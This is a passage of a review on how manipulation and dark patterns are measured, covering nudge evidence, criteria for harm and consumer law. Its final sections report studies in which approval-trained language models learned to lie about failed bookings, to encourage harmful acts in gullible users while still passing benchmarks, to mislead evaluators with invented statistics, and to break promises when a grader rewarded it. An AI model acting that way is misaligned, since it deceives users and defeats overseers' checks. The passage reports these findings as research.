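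The results are limited because participants were assigned the goal of keeping their viewing private and lost nothing by failing. Someone with a strong reason of their own for privacy might have tried harder. But participants also had an advantage over ordinary customers, few of whom start a free trial with privacy as their only task.

Shopping is harder to study, and the evidence is weaker. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) showed about 1,200 people a food supplement and asked them to rate their urge to buy it from 1 to 7. The average was 3.78 in the control group, 4.22 with a message that only five were left, 4.31 with a message that the item was in high demand and 4.38 with a customer's testimonial. These differences from the control group are between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Nobody bought anything,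 so the study doesn't show how much the messages would change actual purchases.

In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether waiting, listing reasons for and against buying, or doing a distracting task would reduce shoppers' urge to buy. The urge fell after all three. But when they compared separate groups, some remedies did little against some dark patterns, so part of the fall may have come from asking people the same question twice.

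### How much should published effects be discounted?

Researchers are more likely to write up a study that finds an effect, and journals are more likely to publish it. This publication bias inflates estimates most when studies are small. Suppose a design really raises acceptance from 11% to 14%, and many teams test it with 200 people in each group. With groups this small, a difference must exceed 6 points to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, every published estimate in favour of the design will be at least twice the true effect.

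Publication bias may have greatly inflated the measured effects of nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small to medium. It also found signs of moderate publication bias. In a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data using a statistical model of which results get published. They estimated an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations and could not rule out zero.

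Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about unpublished studies. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the problem by obtaining every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. Their 2022 article, *RCTs to Scale*, covers 126 trials with 23 million people. The average nudge in these trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. They estimate from a model that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

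Dividing every published dark pattern effect by six would still be a mistake, for two reasons. First, the starting rates differed again. The academic nudges increased take-up by 33% of its original level and the government ones by 8%, so the relative gap is only fourfold. Second, and more importantly, the government trials mostly changed the wording or layout of letters and emails, and very few changed a default. They are a good guide to the effect of rephrasing a message, but a much weaker guide to the effect of removing the refuse button from a screen.

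Maier and colleagues found that effects still varied between interventions after their correction, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero. Mertens and colleagues found that changing the structure of a choice, such as its default or the effort each option takes, worked better than changing the information people received.

### Which findings hold up

The evidence is strongest for friction. Obstruction raised acceptance in both of Luguri and Strahilevitz's studies, and hiding the option to refuse changed choices in both browser experiments. The larger browser experiment measured the effect during a week of ordinary browsing, so there is no need to guess how much a survey result would shrink outside the survey. Publication bias is unlikely to explain an effect that removes two thirds of refusals and appears in several independent samples.

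Defaults also work, but the size of their effect depends heavily on whether people can dismiss the notice without reading it. Pre-ticked boxes changed nearly every submitted answer on the German website, whereas the preselected button in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second study had a smaller effect than obstruction.

Concealing an option behind another page has worked repeatedly in the field, but the evidence for concealing a price in small print comes from a single survey, Luguri and Strahilevitz's second study. The effect in that survey was large enough that it was probably not a fluke, but we don't know how much of it would remain on a real payment page.

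The reported effects of colour, order and persuasive wording deserve the most scepticism because they are small enough for selective publication to create or inflate, and they change with the setting. Scarcity messages did not increase sales of protection plans in one experiment but slightly increased the urge to buy a supplement in another. Highlighting a button added 6 to 12 points where people could overlook it and almost nothing on banners that required an answer.

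The cookie experiments also involve a choice that costs no money. They show that a few seconds of extra effort can stop people from refusing something they would otherwise refuse, but they don't measure how many people would accept a monthly charge to avoid the same effort.

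## Does a changed choice show that someone was manipulated or harmed?

Even a large shift in people's choices can come from honest advice. A financial adviser might point out the monthly fee in a protection plan's small print, and half the clients who were about to sign up might change their minds. That is a larger effect than most dark patterns have, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation.

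To get from a measured shift to a verdict, researchers need a criterion, and three are in use. Under the choice-shift criterion, an influence counts as evidence of manipulation if it changes what people choose. Under the welfare criterion, it counts as harmful only if it leaves people worse off by a stated standard. Under the process criterion, it is manipulative if it works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning, whatever the result. They often disagree:

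| Case | Did the choice change? | Is the person worse off? | Did the influence bypass or corrupt reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser explains a hidden fee and the client turns the plan down | Yes | No | No |
| A seller invents a wave of burglaries, and the alarm the buyer gets later stops a real burglar | Yes | No | Yes |
| A shop's fake countdown clock fails to hurry a customer | No | No | It was meant to |
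| An honest adviser recommends a sound investment, which then collapses | Yes | Yes | No |

### The case for and against each criterion

The choice-shift criterion is the easiest to apply because researchers can count choices without knowing what people were thinking or deciding what is good for them. Luguri and Strahilevitz turned it into a rule, discussed in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, that a design is a dark pattern if it more than doubles the acceptance rate of an alternative design. They reason that if the rate more than doubles, the design caused more than half of the acceptances, so any given acceptance is more likely than not due to the design. In their first study, the mild screens raised acceptance from 11.3% to 25.8%, so the screens caused at least 14.5 of the 25.8 percentage points, or 56% of acceptances.

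The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what caused the acceptances. An adviser could also double acceptance by showing people that a plan is a bargain. The rule also can't flag a design when most people would accept anyway. In the larger browser experiment, 65% accepted all cookies on the neutral banner. No design can double that, so hiding the "reject" button would pass no matter how many refusals it prevented.

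Most people object to dark patterns because they take users' money, privacy or time, and the welfare criterion fits that objection. It also separates a preselected answer that helps people from one that sells them unwanted insurance. But it makes the verdict depend on luck, because the seller who invented the burglaries accidentally helped the buyer, while the honest adviser harmed the client.

Researchers can remove much of the luck by judging a choice by the results that someone could have expected at the time. Most people who buy an alarm because of an invented crime wave will never need it, so the lie is harmful on average. But this approach misses the problem when a doctor exaggerates a risk to frighten a patient into taking a medicine that is worth taking. The patient can expect to benefit, so the exaggeration does not count as harmful by the welfare criterion, even though the doctor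 has taken a decision that belonged to the patient.

The process criterion gives grounds for complaint even when an attempt at manipulation fails. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes "process harm", which manipulation always causes because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, from "outcome harm", which it causes only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. The study measures the two separately, as propensity and efficacy. One reason is that, before a developer releases a model, testers can observe what it writes much more reliably than they can predict how it will affect the public.

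But much acceptable influence doesn't work through reasoning either. Enrolling workers in a pension by default raises participation because people tend to leave things as they are. Few of those workers weigh the arguments, and many would be glad to have been enrolled. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* raises a related objection, that a standard of independent decision-making assumes an idealised person, whereas people usually decide with limited information and little time to think.

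Ordinary people seem to care about both how a choice is influenced and whether it causes harm. In *Defining the Boundaries of Marketing Influence*, Leszczyńska showed each participant in a nationally representative sample one of twelve scenarios about a dating app. The app either presented a choice neutrally or used one of three tactics: nagging, a visual design that favoured one answer, or a "roach motel", which makes a choice easy to enter and hard to leave. The decision was harmless, risked the user's privacy or risked their money. Participants judged practices that could harm privacy to be less acceptable than harmless ones. They also judged some tactics more harshly than the neutral design, whether or not the decision carried a risk of harm. Public opinion can't settle what manipulation is, but these answers suggest that a test based only on harm would miss part of what people object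 to.

### What to measure under each standard

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* argues that researchers should say which standard they are applying before they choose a measurement. The four standards it describes are the welfare of the individual user, the welfare of society, the aims of existing regulation, and the user's autonomy, meaning the right to act on one's own reasons. It then explains how to study a trick question under each standard.

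| Standard | What the researcher wants to know | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual welfare | Do people end up with what they wanted? | Randomly assign people to the confusing or the clear wording, and compare their choices with their preferences or the money they lose |
| Collective welfare | Does the design damage trust in online services? | Run the same kind of experiment, and ask about trust before and after |
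| Regulatory aims | Is consent "informed and unambiguous", as European data protection law requires? | Show people the screen and ask what each option does |
| Autonomy | Do people know they have a choice? | Ask whether they noticed the options |

A researcher cannot answer any of these questions from a choice shift alone. Even the first row requires knowing what people wanted as well as what they picked. The regulatory measurement may not need a comparison group. Under American guidelines on social media advertising, for example, an undisclosed advertisement is objectionable if it misleads "a significant minority" of consumers. A survey could directly measure how many consumers are misled, although someone would still have to decide what share counts as a significant minority.

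The measurement for autonomy is the weakest. It works for a trick question, because confusion hides the options, but it would not work for nagging, because a person who gives in to the tenth request knows that refusing was possible. Researchers could ask people whether they felt free to refuse, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did, but their answers would also be imperfect evidence, because someone who never notices the influence will feel free.

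The collective standard covers harm to people who never saw the screen. For example, some games reward players for letting the game send messages to all their friends. A player may understand this and think it a fair trade. Measuring that player's welfare or reasoning would then reveal no problem, even though the friends still get the messages.

### If choices depend on the frame, which one counts?

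Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. If someone takes tea when coffee is available, they conclude that the person prefers tea, and they call this a revealed preference. This method fails when the same person would decline a plan on a plain screen but accept it at the same price on another, because the two choices imply opposite preferences. Even the choice on the plain screen may not reflect the person's true preference, because that screen's wording and button order might also have affected it.

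In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without deciding which preference is the true one. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is any feature of the setting, such as which option is preselected, that may affect the choice but that an outsider judging the person's welfare would ignore. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation.

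An option x is then "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available:

x P\* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every situation (X, d) in which X contains both x and y.

When framing makes no difference and choices are otherwise consistent, P\* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. When framing changes what a person chooses, P\* ranks only the pairs on which their choices agree. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking has no cycles, such as a above b, b above c and c above a, and that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes count a person's own choice as a bad one.

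If the mild screens in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first study put off nobody who would have accepted the plain offer, then 11.3% of people would accept on either screen, 74.2% would refuse on either, and 14.5% would refuse on the plain screen and accept on the mild one. The rule gives a clear answer for the first two groups, which make up 85.5% of people. But for the 14.5% whose choices the design changed, it ranks neither accepting nor refusing above the other.

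Bernheim and Rangel propose disregarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. In their example, a person chooses x after hearing a description of the options and y after getting part of the description in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation like this one that conflicts with the person's choices in sound situations. American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left make a mistake in this sense, because they would not step out if they had noticed the traffic coming from the right. A simple test of what the person knew may be enough to show that a situation is suspect.

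In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second study, half of those who accepted when asked the trick question didn't know they had. A researcher can reasonably disregard their answers and rely on choices made when the wording was clear. This approach would also work for the hidden price if a follow-up question showed that people had missed it.

Obstruction is a harder case, because a person who accepts to avoid four more screens has understood the situation. But a researcher could treat the extra screens as part of the option, so that "refuse now" and "refuse after four more screens" are different options and the person's choices no longer conflict. Someone who refuses on the plain screen and accepts on the obstructed one prefers refusing now to accepting, and accepting to refusing after four more screens. The design removed the option the person liked best, so it did harm by the ordinary standard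 of revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel suggest one way to separate an option from its presentation but let analysts draw the line differently, and the finding of harm here depends on where they draw it.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people which of their two choices they stand by only produces another choice, made in another setting. Suppose a person plans on Monday to eat fruit on Tuesday, then picks cake when Tuesday comes. If asked on Monday which choice should count, they will probably say fruit again. Choices alone therefore can't settle which one should count. A researcher can still adopt considered, informed approval as the standard and say so openly, which is often more useful than having no verdict.

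A more serious objection is that disregarding suspect choices brings back the judgements that the method was supposed to avoid. A company could argue that the choices made on the plain screen are the suspect ones, because that screen lets people forget how costly identity theft can be. Bernheim and Rangel think such disputes are manageable because they concern whether people processed the available information, and researchers can gather evidence on that. This is reasonable for confusion but much less so for emotional appeals, where people may have all the facts and still disagree about how much fear should influence a choice.

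The method also needs to know what each person would choose on both screens, and dark pattern experiments record only one of those choices.

### A good average effect can hide harm

Even when researchers know which way people ought to move, a change in that direction may not show that people are better off. For example, a warning label that reduces purchases of sugary drinks may not do good overall, even if most people drink too much sugar. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using an imaginary market with two kinds of customer. "Inattentives" ignore their health and drink too much, while "health nuts" already drink the amount that is best for them.

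Suppose a drink's customers are split equally between inattentives and health nuts. Inattentives drink ten cans a week and would be better off with six, while health nuts drink two, which suits them. The average is six cans and the ideal average is four. A warning label is then added, which the inattentives don't notice but which scares the health nuts into giving up the drink. Average consumption falls to five cans, closer to the ideal, but the inattentives are no better off and the health nuts are worse off.

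Allcott and colleagues looked for this effect in two online experiments. In one, people chose between hypothetical leases of two cars, one of which used more fuel. The researchers used earlier survey answers to calculate what the difference was worth to each person, and paid people more if their choices matched that value. In the other, people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth of them received a drink they had picked, with its price deducted from their payment. For the drinks experiment, the researchers estimated each person's bias from questions about nutrition and self-control.

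The labels reduced demand for the less fuel-efficient car and the sugary drinks, as intended. But their effects varied from person to person, with a standard deviation three times the average effect for cars and twice the average for drinks. The car labels did not have larger effects on people who were making larger errors, and the drink labels had larger effects on people who were making smaller errors.

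The researchers estimated that the drink labels slightly increased total surplus, which is the sum of gains and losses to buyers, sellers and everyone else, measured in money. They estimated that the car labels slightly reduced it. Both kinds of label would have reduced total surplus if the government had already set the best possible tax on each product. Graphic warnings cut demand for sugary drinks more than a magnified nutrition label did, but produced less total surplus than that label.

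The estimates depend on how well the researchers measured bias. In the car experiment, they based the correct answer on what people had said about themselves, but nobody was actually leasing a car. In the drinks experiment, the purchases were real, but identifying who was biased depended on the researchers' assumptions about knowledge and self-control. Allcott and colleagues doubt that their exact figures apply outside the experiments, but the general point doesn't depend on those figures and also applies to chatbots. For example, an assistant that makes users more cautious about borrowing could deter people who need a loan without affecting those who borrow recklessly.

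A nudge can also burden people whose choices it doesn't change. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) studied letters that compare a household's energy use with that of others. After people had received some of the letters and knew what they were like, the study used a series of choices with real consequences to measure how much they would pay to keep getting them. The letters increased welfare, but the usual way of evaluating them overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7 because it ignored costs to recipients.

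Dark pattern experiments can also miss effects on people whose choices don't change. Some people sat through the countdowns on Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens and still refused. If we measure only the shift in choices, we count them as unaffected, even though their mood was worse.

### Practical signs that someone was harmed

The clearest evidence of a bad choice is that someone picked a dominated option, one that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. If an assistant leads someone to buy a plan for $9 a month when the same company sells the same plan for $3, the loss is clear without a theory of welfare. Experimenters can build such options into a test. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and people may resist a push towards something plainly worse while giving in to a push towards one of two options that are hard to compare. A model that never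 gets anyone to pick a dominated option may therefore still steer people when the choice involves trade-offs.

Cancellation and non-use are behaviours, so researchers can measure them without relying on what people say. How to interpret them depends on the product. Someone who never opens a language app has probably wasted the subscription, but fire insurance can be worth buying even if the customer never makes a claim. A low cancellation rate can also result from another dark pattern. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* gives the example of a clothing company that let customers join online but made them telephone to leave.

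It is safer to compare cancellations among everyone who saw each design than only among those who accepted. The people who accept on a pushy screen are a different group from those who accept on a plain one, so comparing only them loses the benefit of random assignment. Suppose that, of every 100 people shown each screen, 11 accept on the plain screen and 2 of them cancel, while 26 accept on the pushy screen and 14 of them cancel. The pushy screen produces 15 extra sales and 12 extra cancellations, so it adds only 3 lasting sales.

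Regret seems a more direct measure because people are judging their own choices, but it misses those who don't know they made a purchase. People who do know may talk themselves into being satisfied, as some who accepted the plan after the aggressive screens may have done. People can also regret following honest advice that turned out badly. Regret is most useful when researchers ask everyone in both groups whether they regret anything and exactly what, because "I didn't realise there was a fee" points to a different problem from "I stopped needing it".

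Another approach is to give people the full facts and let them choose again. If many reverse their decisions, the original ones probably rested on something they didn't know. Some people will stick to their first answer to stay consistent. As with the trick question, researchers would also need a comparison group to show how many people change their answers just because they were asked twice. This measure detects deception well but pressure poorly, because a person who gave in to nagging already had all the facts. Someone also has to decide what the full facts are, and that decision could itself influence people's choices.

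Delayed wellbeing is the measure closest to what the welfare criterion is about. Researchers could ask people some months later how satisfied they are with their lives, finances or friendships. But one subscription, or one piece of bad advice, has little effect compared with everything else that happens in those months. If a design lowered wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, a study would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Bernheim also argues that there are serious conceptual difficulties both in treating measured wellbeing as the standard of welfare and in inferring wellbeing from choices. Delayed wellbeing makes more sense as a measure for an assistant that someone talks to every day than for a screen they see once.

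### When the influence changes what people want

Most of these measures rely on the person's later attitudes, which the influence itself can change. Imagine a companion chatbot that gradually persuades a user that her friends don't understand her. After three months, she uses the service daily, has no regrets, says she is content, and renews after reading a full account of how it works. She is better off by her present preferences but worse off by the ones she had at the start, because she has lost her friends.

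The earlier preferences are not necessarily the real ones. A good music teacher may lead a pupil to love pieces she used to find dull. Like the chatbot user, the pupil would have no regrets and would gladly sign up again, but nobody thinks the teacher wronged her. The two cases differ in how the change came about, for example whether the chatbot told the truth about the friends and whether the user had a fair chance to hear the other side. Later answers don't reveal this difference, so a welfare measure has to be combined with the process criterion here.

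Experiments can still show that a change took place. Researchers can record what people want at the start and then compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. When nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. A randomly assigned comparison group could serve the same purpose for chatbot users. It would show what users would probably have wanted on average without the chatbot, but not what each person would have wanted. Whether they ought to want that is still a matter of judgement.

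### Legal tests

Legislators and courts also had to choose between these criteria, and they mostly combined them.

| Rule | Method of influence | Changed decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law, misleading and aggressive practices | Must mislead or unduly pressure people | Must be actual or likely | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Must be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Required | Must be significant, and actual or reasonably likely |
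| US law on deception | Must be likely to mislead | Must concern something likely to affect people's choices | Not required |
| US law on unfairness | No particular method | People could not reasonably avoid the harm | Must be substantial and not outweighed by benefits |

Under the main EU law on selling to consumers, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, one test is whether a practice makes the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to. A dark pattern experiment is well suited to measuring this. But honest advertising changes decisions too, so the trader must also have misled people or put undue pressure on them. The directive bans some tactics outright, including false claims that an offer is about to end, whether or not they changed anyone's decision.

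Article 5 of the AI Act uses similar language but also requires harm. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a different decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so heavy, the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading. The guidelines, published in February 2025, are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

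The guidelines specifically mention chatbots. Under them, providers of general-purpose systems should take proportionate steps before release to prevent manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so it could cover a model that picked up manipulative habits in training, despite the word "purposefully". The harm requirement is probably a bigger obstacle to applying the prohibition. A chatbot that tricked users into a small monthly charge might break consumer law, which still applies to AI systems, without harming any one person enough to fall under Article 5.

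American consumer protection law tests for deception and harm separately. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, can act against a deceptive practice without proving that it injured anyone. To show that a practice is unfair, the agency has to prove substantial injury, which Leszczyńska notes has mainly meant financial or physical harm. Manipulation that involves no falsehood and harms only people's privacy or freedom of choice can therefore meet neither test.

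Even where the law doesn't require proof of an effect, evidence of one can help. In the Ninth Circuit case *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com Llc* (2006), a group of companies had posted about 4.4 million offers of internet access. Most of the envelopes contained a cheque for $3.50, attached to something that looked like an invoice. Under the small print on the back, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to a monthly fee. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, about one for every 20 mailings. The companies charged them $19.95 or $29.95 a month through their telephone bills, but less than 1% of them ever logged on.

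The judges held that the mailing was deceptive because it looked like a refund. They did not need proof that it had fooled anyone, but they called such proof "highly probative" and found it in the usage records. They wrote that it was reasonable to infer that most of the other 99% had not realised they were buying anything. The inference was strong because people who knowingly pay for internet access normally use it. The companies' offer of a telephone number for refunds did not change the ruling.

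In their defence, the companies produced a survey in which 87.9% of 256 people who read the back of the offer understood that cashing the cheque meant buying the service. The judges were not persuaded, because the survey showed that people could understand the small print once someone had pointed it out, but had not tested whether they would notice it on their own.

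## Does training on human approval teach models to steer people?

Evidence that a chatbot steers people doesn't show whether training on human approval caused this behavior, because models also learn flattery and sales talk from the text they are trained on before anyone rates their replies. To find out what approval training adds, researchers have to compare versions of a model that had more of it with versions that had less. They have done this with simulated users, paid evaluators and customers of a live product.

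### How ratings come to reward influence

A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a reply when they read it. That depends partly on how good the reply was, but also on what the person believed, what mood they were in and how much they could see. A reply can change all of these. If a chatbot says that a failed booking went through, the user believes it, is pleased about the trip and gives a sincere thumbs-up, which the developer records as a sign of a satisfied customer.

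Training then makes replies like this one more common. Suppose that a model falsely confirms 1% of failed bookings. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the false confirmations and to 30% of the honest error reports. After each round, the developer trains the model to copy the mix of replies that got a thumbs-up. False confirmations then rise from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45% and 71% over five rounds. In general, if users like the false replies at rate a and the honest ones at rate b, then after n rounds:

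odds of a false reply = starting odds × (a ÷ b)ⁿ

In the example, the odds triple each round. A much smaller advantage has the same effect more slowly. If users liked 33% of the false confirmations and 30% of the honest reports, it would take about 48 rounds for false confirmations to outnumber honest reports.

Real training methods are more complicated, and many penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point. But as in the example, training can only reinforce a reply that the model produces at least occasionally, so it cannot raise a rate that starts at zero.

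Williams and colleagues list several reasons people might reward replies that are bad for them. People like to have their views confirmed. They usually rate a reply before they see its consequences, and they often can't see what the chatbot did. A few may deliberately reward harmful replies.

### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether feedback gaming would emerge in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to other language models that the researchers had prompted to act as users. These simulated users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings. They repeated the process with each new version until the ratings stopped improving.

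There were four settings:

| Setting | What users tended to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | No mention of the booking error | To say the booking had worked, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book |
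| Advice on a risky action, such as trying smoking | The conversation after they took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, which led more users to go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model mostly behaved well, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave poor advice about risky actions. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model.

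Not every user in the therapy-style setting would realistically reward encouragement to do something harmful, so Williams and colleagues repeated the training with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, the same model gave opposite advice to two users whose stories were almost identical, except that one was easily led and the other independent. The model could also learn to target the 2% when their descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible.

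Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behavior. The researchers ran the trained models through published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. The scores did not change at all for the model that had learned to target 2% of users. This is expected if a model misbehaves only in response to particular cues, because a general benchmark is unlikely to contain them.

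The obvious remedies did not work reliably either. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, and in some runs these made up three quarters of it. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy-style setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead. The question about the weather in New York is an example. It hides the error just as a lie does, and it is harder to catch because a user who gives up on the trip never finds out that the booking failed.

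The filter failed partly because it checked one conversation at a time. A question about the weather is harmless in most conversations and becomes suspicious only when it appears every time a booking fails.

In some tests, the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, which they hadn't done during training. The model nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user. This isn't strong evidence of the model's aims, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. But it suggests that someone checking the reasoning for an admission of bad intent would usually not find one.

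### How much can simulated users show?

The experiments used simulated users, so no real person was misled. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what these users would reward, and the model learned to provide it. A sceptic could say that the researchers built the result into the experiments.

Williams and colleagues reply that the feedback only has to be realistic for a small minority, since models learned to single out the exploitable users even when they were 2% of the total. They also argue that the cause is imperfect feedback, which every developer has to work with, rather than their particular training method. Experiments with real people would have been expensive, and it would be hard to justify repeatedly giving them a chatbot that might encourage them to take drugs.

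This is a good reply to the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users, but it doesn't show that real ratings carry a clear enough signal for a model to find the exceptions. The simulated users rated conversations consistently. Most real users rate almost nothing, and someone whom a chatbot has encouraged to relapse may be angry with it the next day. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic of the four, because users who took the harmful action went on to have a good experience. It is also the only setting in which they directly measured whether users took a harmful action, and the users whose choices shifted were played by a language model.

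The experiments are strong evidence that if some users reward harmful influence and a model can tell who they are, ordinary training can teach it to target them. They don't show how often people reward such influence, which researchers would need to study with human participants.

### Paid evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

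They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. The researchers had people judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after approval training. For the reading task, they hired 35 people on Upwork, a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

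As is usual, the researchers used an automatic score that stood in for human approval, so no human rated the answers during training. For the reading task, they trained one model with a score based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another with a score based on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programming, a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the score rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

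| | Reading task, score from similar judgements | Reading task, score from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

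The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. In the first column, the evaluators' error rate rose above 50%, which is worse than chance. It also rose by much more than approval did, which suggests that they were rejecting more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The effect was also too widespread to come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, depending on the task and the score. In the most useful check, the researchers trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more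 accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. So training does not automatically make wrong answers more convincing, and the problem arose when the score rewarded answers that looked right.

The trained models misled people in several ways. On the reading task, they invented statistics, quoted selectively from the passage, and argued more consistently for wrong answers than the untrained model did. The untrained model also invented evidence, but less convincingly, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On the programming task, the trained models wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

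This is the clearest evidence so far that approval training can teach a model to mislead real people. It also meets the process criterion, because invented statistics corrupt a person's reasoning whether or not the person ends up worse off. But the evaluators were judging facts under time pressure, with at most a few dollars in bonus pay at stake. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether experts or people with more time would be harder to fool.

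Williams and colleagues think results from paid evaluators probably understate what could happen when models are trained on users' feedback. A model in training normally knows nothing about the evaluator, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal their opinions, worries and weaknesses in the conversation, and a model can adapt to these. This is plausible, but users have more reason than evaluators to care whether the advice is good.

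Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model. Models that researchers have instructed or trained to mislead may therefore be poor substitutes for models that learned to mislead from human approval.

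### Does a model learn what its grader wants?

Training on human approval could teach a model misleading habits even if the model has no representation of being graded. It might also teach the model a more general strategy of predicting what the grader wants and supplying it. A model with that strategy could find new ways to please the grader in situations its training never covered.

The best evidence on this comes from programming, where software does the grading. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in its training. The training run aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so these checkpoints behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released.

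The researchers wanted to know what a checkpoint would do if its grader rewarded one thing and its developer wanted another. They made two copies of it and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses this. The researchers then gave both copies the same test, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job.

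| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late checkpoint, whether the model did what it had promised depended mainly on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report to a regulator, had a similar result.

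The documents always contrast the grader's preferences with the leadership's, because a model that learned only that the grader likes something might infer that its developer likes it too. A change in the model's behaviour could then be an attempt to do what the developer wanted. The researchers had seen models reason this way in earlier trials without this contrast.

Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented European law. When two of the others conflicted, its behaviour changed much less over training, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

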